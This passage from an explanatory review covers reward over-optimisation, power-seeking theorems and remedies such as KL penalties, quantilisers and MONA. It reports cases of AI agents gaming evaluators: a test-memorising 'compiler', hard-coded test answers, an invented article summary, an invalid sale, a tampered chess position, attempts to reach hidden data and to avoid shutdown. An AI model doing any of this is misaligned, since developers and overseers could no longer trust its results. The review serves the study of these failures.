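Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. If α were 1 and β 0.2, the gold score for the best of n would peak at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers. Searching beyond that point would make the answers worse while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

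A larger proxy model or more training data delayed and reduced the damage, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise noticeably more. Normally distributed noise alone would never make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, as the answers moved away from those the proxy was trained on.

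Later experiments found similar curves with other methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted well when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

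Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a law from a theoretical upper bound, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, both for best-of-n and for another way of shifting the policy. These results make it unlikely that over-optimisation was specific to GPT-3. But the gold model still stood in for people, so the experiments don't cover cases where people's judgements differ from what they really want.

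### Sudden shifts in behaviour

The curves are smooth enough to extrapolate, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where extrapolation would have failed. They built nine faulty proxy objectives for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained programs of different sizes on them. In five of the nine cases, the larger programs scored worse on the true objective, and in four of those the decline was sudden.

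In one traffic task, a program controlled cars joining a busy highway. The intended objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, which slightly slowed the other traffic, but larger networks stopped them on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it joins and all 20 slow down to 80 km/h, the average speed is 80. If it never joins, it never finishes its journey, but the others can drive at 100 and the average speed is 95.

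The decline may have been so abrupt because a network either has or has not learned to block the merge. Tests on smaller networks gave little warning of it, and neither did the correlation between the two objectives, which was positive in most of the tasks where hacking occurred. Like increasing the network's size, giving it more training, finer control of the car or better information could also lower the true result.

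Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be faulty, so their result of five out of nine can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice. But it does show that good results from a proxy with weak optimisers are poor evidence that it will work with stronger ones.

### Why many objectives favour keeping options open

Some behaviour may be useful for so many objectives that it appears whichever one the designers choose. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). A small example illustrates the main idea. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms and stay in one of them. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four endings. In 18 of them, or three quarters, the highest reward is in one of the rooms, so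 the best policy avoids switching off.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as, roughly, the average result an optimal policy can achieve from it over many possible reward functions. If each reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 0.5, and being in the corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers. Their theorem extends this reasoning to larger environments with the right kind of symmetry, where "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

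The result assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that rewards attach to states, and that the policy is optimal. Most importantly, "most" refers to a count of reward functions that includes every way of swapping the rewards among states, and developers do not pick objectives from that list at random. If they give the highest reward to switching off when told to, the optimal policy switches off.

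Turner himself raised an objection in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, arguing that reward changes a network during training but that the trained network need not try to maximise it. The CoinRun program, which ran past the coin it had been rewarded for collecting, fits this description. If so, a theorem about reward-maximising policies is only indirect evidence about trained systems.

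A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement of optimality. It covers any decision-making process that people can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, including some that are far from optimal. This weakens the objection that the earlier result applied only to optimal decision-makers, but the conclusion still rests on counting settings, which doesn't show which ones developers will choose.

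Showing that a system would keep its options open is also not enough to establish that it would do serious harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that Turner's theorem does not support the claim that AI systems would pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe. The robot in the corridor only avoids its own shutdown. Concluding that it would also take resources or control from people requires further premises about what it can do and what it would gain. The theorem is still a reason to check whether an objective rewards resisting correction, because revising a bad objective is one of the main remedies for it.

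### Stopping early and revising the objective

The simplest remedy is to stop searching before the true result declines. On the illustrative curve above, developers would stop after comparing about 1,400 answers. This gives up whatever a better proxy would have gained from further search. To find the peak, developers also need a second measure of quality that the search does not use, such as human judgements. If they check this measure after every small change and keep whatever scores best, it becomes part of the proxy. Early stopping fails when the true result collapses without warning, as with the blocked cars.

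Pan and colleagues tested automatic detectors that compare a program's actions with those of a trusted program. Every detector's accuracy score fell below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

Developers can also stop, revise the proxy and continue. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. The extra rounds require fresh human judgements and do not remove the error caused by ordinary noise.

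Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion for omitted attributes. If the proxy always covers the attributes that currently matter most, and the system wastes no resources, small steps are sure to help. In the website example, the designers would add diversity and well-being once these had fallen to the level of the other two. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not prevent them from changing its objective. Designers could instead forbid any effect on the omitted attributes, but this is hard when there are many of them and nobody has listed them.

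*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that weakening optimisation in general is worthwhile, because it restricts useful planning as much as harmful planning. It is more favourable to *myopic* training, which limits how far ahead a system learns to plan. The system learns from a supervisor's approval of each step instead of from later outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) found that this can prevent multi-step reward hacking, including in a programming task where a language model writes the tests for its own code. However, the system is likely to miss good long-term plans whose early steps the supervisor does not recognise as useful.

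### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Many of the systems described earlier, from the Diplomacy programs to R1-Zero, add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀. They maximise

E[U] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where U is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that the evaluator is most reliable on behaviour like that of π₀. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

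Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the error has a heavy tail. Suppose π₀ produces a certain answer once in a million attempts, and a bug gives that answer a million points. A new policy produces it once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves exactly like π₀. The bug's contribution to the average score rises from 1 to 1,000, while the KL divergence from π₀ is only 0.006. The new policy scores far higher than π₀ but is no more useful.

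The same penalty can be severe for a good new strategy. If π₀ gives a move a probability of one in ten thousand, the figure usually quoted for AlphaGo's move 37, always playing it in that position produces a divergence of 9.2, more than 1,500 times that of the exploit. A strong penalty therefore keeps the system close to what is already known but does not reliably prevent a rare but enormous error.

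Whether this happens in practice depends on the reward model. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores from the larger model. Producing the best of these texts in 1% of its answers would give a policy a divergence of over 13 but raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. A bounded score also rules out the catastrophic case. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, loosening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit, provided that value has no ceiling. But they doubt that real errors are independent, so the good performance of current reward models needs further explanation.

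### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser*, a method with a firmer guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability.

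If P(x) is the trusted probability of action x, the quantiliser takes x with probability at most P(x)/q. For any harm h(x) that is never negative, therefore,

Σ Q(x) h(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(x) h(x)

where Q is the quantiliser's distribution. Expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q, even if the designers have no idea what the harm is. If the trusted actions cause a crash once in a billion trades, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten million.

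With normally distributed values and errors, as in the first example, the price of this protection is easy to calculate:

| Fraction kept, q | Greatest increase in expected harm | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1.88 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 2.38 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | 2.80 |

Each further tenfold increase in possible harm brings a smaller improvement. Picking the best of n independent samples from the trusted distribution has a similar bound on harm, because an action's chance of appearing among them is at most n times its original probability. For n = 100, the chosen sample was worth 1.77, slightly less than the quantiliser's 1.88 under the same limit on harm.

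The bound is only as good as the trusted distribution. A person's actions may be safe on average, but random computer programs or random trades may not be. *When to use quantilization* explains that the method gives the best guaranteed result when the proxy's omissions can only make things worse. The method also assumes that a teacher may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

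Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes 20 choices in a row, a particular sequence can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the trusted policy. Applying the method once to whole plans avoids this, but the trusted policy may produce good plans so rarely that a quantiliser with a safe value of q seldom selects one.

### Proxies that correlate with the true objective

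Nearly every proxy is hackable under the strict definition from Skalse and colleagues. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues propose a more practical definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

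*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition, which it calls less strict. It proves that, given its assumptions, the proxies it repairs with feedback are not hackable under this definition.

The correlation r limits how much can go wrong near the base policy. If each reward is measured in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · D) / r

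D measures how differently the new policy and the base policy distribute their time over states and actions. It is the square root of the average of (w − 1)², where w is how often the new policy visits a state and takes a given action there, divided by how often the base policy does. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 at D = 1.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.31. At D = 2, the same proxy gain guarantees only that any true loss is at most 0.25.

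The distance D covers the states a policy reaches as well as its choice of actions in each state. A driver who takes one different turning may spend the rest of the journey on unfamiliar roads, even though almost every action is the same as before. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues found that KL penalties on actions could be ineffective for this reason, and proposed penalising differences in the states visited. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL penalty on the states visited is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors.

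To use the bound, developers must estimate how often a policy visits each state, which is difficult in large environments, and how well the proxy correlates with an objective they cannot measure directly. The bound also gives no protection if the new policy reaches a state that the base policy never visits, because D is then infinite. For example, it can support a modest improvement on ordinary driving but not a manoeuvre that no driver has tried.

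## How systems exploit their evaluators, and what reduces it

The highest-scoring transaction scheduler that Oved and colleagues found left out 99 of every 100 transactions. They had run three program-search systems, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on this task. Each program received three workloads of 100 transactions and had to put them in an order that finished quickly. Its score was

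1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

where the makespan is the time the schedule takes. The evaluator checked only that a schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained. A list with a single transaction passes that check and finishes almost at once.

| System | Best score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 |
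| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 |

AdaEvolve's best score was about four times any earlier result, which would make most researchers suspicious. OpenEvolve's best program completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third. This exploit is easier to miss because the program's score was 13% above EvoX's, which looks like ordinary progress.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction schedule, so a researcher would have had about a 5% chance of seeing it in one run and about a 15% chance in three. Those two runs also raised AdaEvolve's average, which was 4,766 per run, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploiting runs scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last instead of first.

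The remedy is an exact check that every transaction appears in the schedule. Oved and colleagues recommend one, but they kept the official evaluator so their scores would stay comparable with earlier work. Their results therefore don't show which system would find the best complete schedule.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a similar omission. OpenEvolve had to write a function that chooses which tokens a language model keeps in a memory of limited size. The evaluator did not check that the number of tokens matched the memory budget, and the search found a program that exploited this. In both cases, a human programmer would have taken the missing condition for granted.

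### Conditions checked only at sample points

Some conditions, such as a function being positive everywhere, cover infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found loopholes where their evaluators checked such conditions only at separate points.

Here is a simple version of the problem. The task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the smallest possible area under it. The right answer is zero everywhere. If the evaluator checks the sign only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a program can return

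f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

This function is zero at all 11 points and negative everywhere else, so it passes with an area of −0.5. Checking 1,001 points doesn't help, because −sin²(1000πx) passes that test with the same area.

The check is exact if the evaluator accepts only functions made of straight segments that join at the checked points. Such a function is never negative if its value at every join is zero or more. The restriction excludes some functions, but it leaves nothing unchecked between the points. For a formula that has to hold in infinitely many cases, a proof in Lean is also an exact check, provided the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

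Georgiev and colleagues also found that when a set-up relied on answers from cheap language models, AlphaEvolve exploited errors in those answers instead of solving the problem.

### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* gives the fullest account of how people deal with such loopholes. Google DeepMind researchers gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. Several of them published papers on their results.

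AlphaEvolve could not change the evaluation function, but it still produced programs that misled the evaluator. One defined a new type of list with its own definition of "length". If an evaluator scores a solution by the number of items in a list, such a program could return three items and report a thousand. The evaluator can guard against this by copying the items into an ordinary list and counting them itself.

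The researchers tried to catch exploits before an experiment began. Catching them early matters because a full run can take days and thousands of calls to a language model. A language model called a critique agent compared each set-up with a list of known exploits, and users could briefly test their evaluation function. The researchers considered the critique effective at finding common exploits, and users found it helpful. But new exploits still often appeared during the runs, and one participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The researchers acknowledge they have limited evidence for how well their tools work.

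Participants therefore tended to start with a short experiment, watch what AlphaEvolve did, and restart with a revised evaluator. They rarely read the programs, which could be over 1,000 lines long. Instead, they looked at the shape of the score curve and pictures of the constructions, which let them spot a meaningless solution quickly.

Researchers using AlphaEvolve also revised their goals when the score did not distinguish a near miss from a failure. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in many dimensions) as possible, but AlphaEvolve made little progress with such a score. The mathematician suggested giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that a solution for 99% of them might look nothing like a solution for all. A member of the DeepMind team proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass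 through incomplete solutions but would still prefer complete ones.

A score that accepts only complete solutions is harder to exploit, but it may give the search no direction. Partial credit provides direction but also creates new ways to score well without solving the problem. To address this, one participant kept a separate measure and asked for the best score "that has no violations".

### Passing the tests an agent can see

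Software developers usually cannot write an exact check for a whole program, so they rely on a finite set of tests. Coding agents are language models that can write, run and edit code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better these agents do on tests they can see than on tests they cannot. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

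Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and each of them covers one feature. The held-out tests combine those features in the ways a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The written specification requires everything in both sets, so a correct program should pass both. The measure is

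gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

All the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Three of the programs show what can lie behind a gap:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
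| Database with features that work only separately | 100% | 35% |

A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor. OpenAI's agent Codex produced the first "compiler" in the table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. Codex's program then recognised each test and printed the stored result. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. AIDE, the search program controlling the run, ranked the lookup table above the real compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

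Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that term is too broad. They found few deliberate exploits when they examined the programs. In the most common failure, as in the database, each feature worked separately but the parts did not share the information needed to work together. A person who had only tested the features one by one could easily have written the same program. The gap is better understood as how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the cause.

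The gap grows with the size of the task. The largest gaps were about 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues note that some small tasks involve difficult interactions between features, while some large ones divide easily into separate parts.

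### What held-out tests can and cannot do

Held-out tests let a developer find and reject a lookup table written by an agent, as long as the search never uses their results, but they don't stop the agent from writing one. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better agent software, the code that connects a language model to its tools. On the 30 security tasks used in the search, one version worked every time and blocked every attack, while the original software scored 46.7. The perfect score turned out to be an artefact. In runs of another search method, some versions had copied the pattern of crashes in the search tasks into their code. *Harmony Harness* therefore argues for judging security on tasks that the search does not optimise.

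A developer could instead give the agent better tests. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and kept the held-out tests the same. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly moved. Richer tests seem to help when an agent can build the right program but has had no sign that it needs to. They do little when the agent cannot build that program, and the agent may then have more tests to work around.

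A held-out test is also of little use if it resembles the visible ones too closely. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the test files, but held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. In three cases, Anthropic's agent Claude Code wrote a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general but passed both sets, because the tests as a whole covered the problem badly and the random sample had the same gaps. The held-out tests in SpecBench were more revealing because they checked something the visible tests did not.

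Gabor and colleagues' results also show why tests need to be correct. The tests for nine of the 154 problems were faulty. Some accepted only one of several valid answers, and others broke the rules of the problem, so a correct solution could fail.

| Agent | Wrote test answers into its code, 145 sound problems | Wrote test answers into its code, 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44% |
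| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22% |

The last column represents only four, three and two problems, and all three language models date from 2025, but the difference is large enough to suggest that repairing faulty tests would remove many exploits. Claude Code's low rate on the sound problems excludes its shortcuts, which Gabor and colleagues count separately and which made up another 21% of its solutions.

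### Judges and human reviewers

Gabor and colleagues also had language models read the agents' final code and classify it as a genuine attempt, a shortcut or an exploit. These judges did much better than the held-out tests. On the sound problems, GPT-5 missed none of the known cases and raised one false alarm, over a program with an adjustable setting. People confirmed the results by reading 27 flagged solutions but only spot-checked the unflagged ones, so the judges may have missed cases that no one knows about. Only 12 cases were confirmed, too few to tell which of the better judges was best.

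A judge is less reliable when a search selects for its approval. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 project by Samvelyan and colleagues that searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A reward model scored how unsafe each answer was, and the search kept the highest-scoring prompts. Many of these worked, but others made the reward model label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compared answers with each other, which was harder to exploit.

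In Gabor and colleagues' study, the agents received no reward for getting past the judge, so the judge's good results may not carry over to a search that uses it as an evaluator. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), uses a judge during the search, but only after a program has been scored. The judge, a separate agent, reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper does not build new programs on any that the judge flags. This keeps one exploit with a very high score from taking over the population, as the one-transaction schedule could have done. An exploit the judge misses can still spread, so people still need to read the best programs at the end.

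### Scoring code that the system cannot change

An agent that can edit files may be able to change its score without improving its program. OpenEvolve lets users mark the part of a program that the search may rewrite, but it did not enforce this limit when it applied the language model's edits. In a later run of the KV cache project, a program gained its high score by changing code outside the marked part. The researchers discarded it and reported a program from almost 200 rounds earlier.

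The obvious remedy is to keep the scoring code where the system cannot write to it. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models improve agent software, lets the model read past attempts, expected answers and scores, which it needs to find out what went wrong. But the model can write only to its own working files, and the programs that calculate and add up the scores run in a separate system.

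*Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) protects the evaluator in a different way. The task is to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. A program may change almost anything in the training code, including the formula that measures accuracy, so the evaluator replaces that formula and the choice of data with its own versions when it runs the program. The search still cut the training time from 175.2 seconds to 172.7. However, the protection also rules out legitimate improvements to the formula.

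Protecting the scoring code is not enough if a program can read data it should not have. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), an agent searched for scientific equations. In one early run, an error message revealed where the evaluator's files were, and a candidate program used this to find the training data. The researchers then limited error messages to the error type and line number, and repeated the affected runs. An audit of the final runs found that agents still tried to reach hidden data but never succeeded. However, the programs ran as ordinary processes, and the researchers say that real enforcement would require the operating system to block access to the files.

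None of these protections would have stopped the transaction scheduler. It left the evaluator's code and data alone and returned an answer that the evaluator accepted.

### Whether capability, training or search is to blame

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the causes of exploits in eight test settings, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, an agent has to complete several short tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The agent can see that the scoring program checks only the format of each answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and then invented a summary of a nonexistent article. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

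Every leading model in the study exploited the evaluator at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, least often.

To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of models with public weights. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, though in one pair they also used another method. The second model exploited its evaluator more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the programming settings and by 43% in the others. This fits the training, much of which was in programming and mathematics.

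Some of this increase may come from greater ability, since the untrained models often failed to get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that a wrong answer would still score well, but the untrained models may have noticed this without writing it down.

Reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison exploited their evaluators more often at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting where higher effort reduced the rate of exploitation.

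A 2025 study by the research group Palisade supports the same conclusion about training. The group asked language models to beat the chess program Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some reasoning models altered the stored position instead of playing on, while ordinary language models did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe the study as a single toy setting, so it is supporting evidence at most. Evaluators have also been targets in real incidents. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

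In SpecBench, however, more capable models had smaller gaps. All the models did well on the visible tests, but the stronger models' programs also worked on the held-out tests. This does not contradict the results on training. Most of the gap came from poorly connected features, which a more capable model is better at connecting. An exploit also gains a model less on a test it can pass without one. Gabor and colleagues found a similar decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, but they note that these models might use exploits on harder problems instead.

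The choice of search method made no consistent difference. Zhao and colleagues compared AIDE, which branches out from the best program so far, with two methods that revise one program step by step. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three. AIDE gave Codex its best held-out results but gave the open-source agent OpenCode its largest gap. Longer searches did not remove the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Any search method can find an exploit that is available to it, as AIDE did with the lookup table.

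Training has the most direct evidence of the three explanations, because the paired models started from the same point. But the comparison doesn't show which part of the training matters. The models may have learned during training to exploit faulty evaluators, or they may have learned a general style of reasoning that makes them more likely to notice a chance to do so. Outsiders can't settle this without the developers' training records.

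### Giving the agent a way out

The same study tested two remedies that need no new training. The first was to tell the agent what to do if a task was impossible, such as skip it. In the setting with the empty file, this reduced the rate of invented answers to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. It worked less well in the programming settings, where one test required a wrong answer. Across all the impossible tasks, it greatly reduced exploits by models from OpenAI and xAI, but other models' exploit rates barely changed or rose slightly.

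The researchers also told agents not to use the exploit. This lowered the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but exploits in the programming settings fell much less. The instruction named the exact exploit, which a developer can do only after someone has discovered it. A general request to behave well would probably have a smaller effect.

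### Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves

Some exploits take several steps, none of which earns anything until the last. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues prevented such exploits with the myopic training mentioned earlier, which gives a system no reason to learn them. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action at step t by all the rewards that follow:

r_t + r_(t+1) + r_(t+2) + …

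MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be:

r_t + approval_t

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, with a reward of 1 if the program passes. It passes 60% of the time if the tests are thorough and always passes if they are trivial. Ordinary training credits the tests with this later reward, which averages 0.6 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the only reward for the tests is the overseer's approval. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.1, the agent learns to write thorough tests, even though its program will fail more often. The agent also gains nothing from a plan the overseer cannot understand, since it earns no extra approval.

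MONA does not prevent exploits that pay off in a single step. The agent in the example could still write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, because the reward for passing comes immediately. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because single-step exploits are easier to deal with. The transaction scheduler is a single-step exploit, since the program returns one transaction and is scored at once. A check that all 100 transactions were in the schedule would have prevented it.
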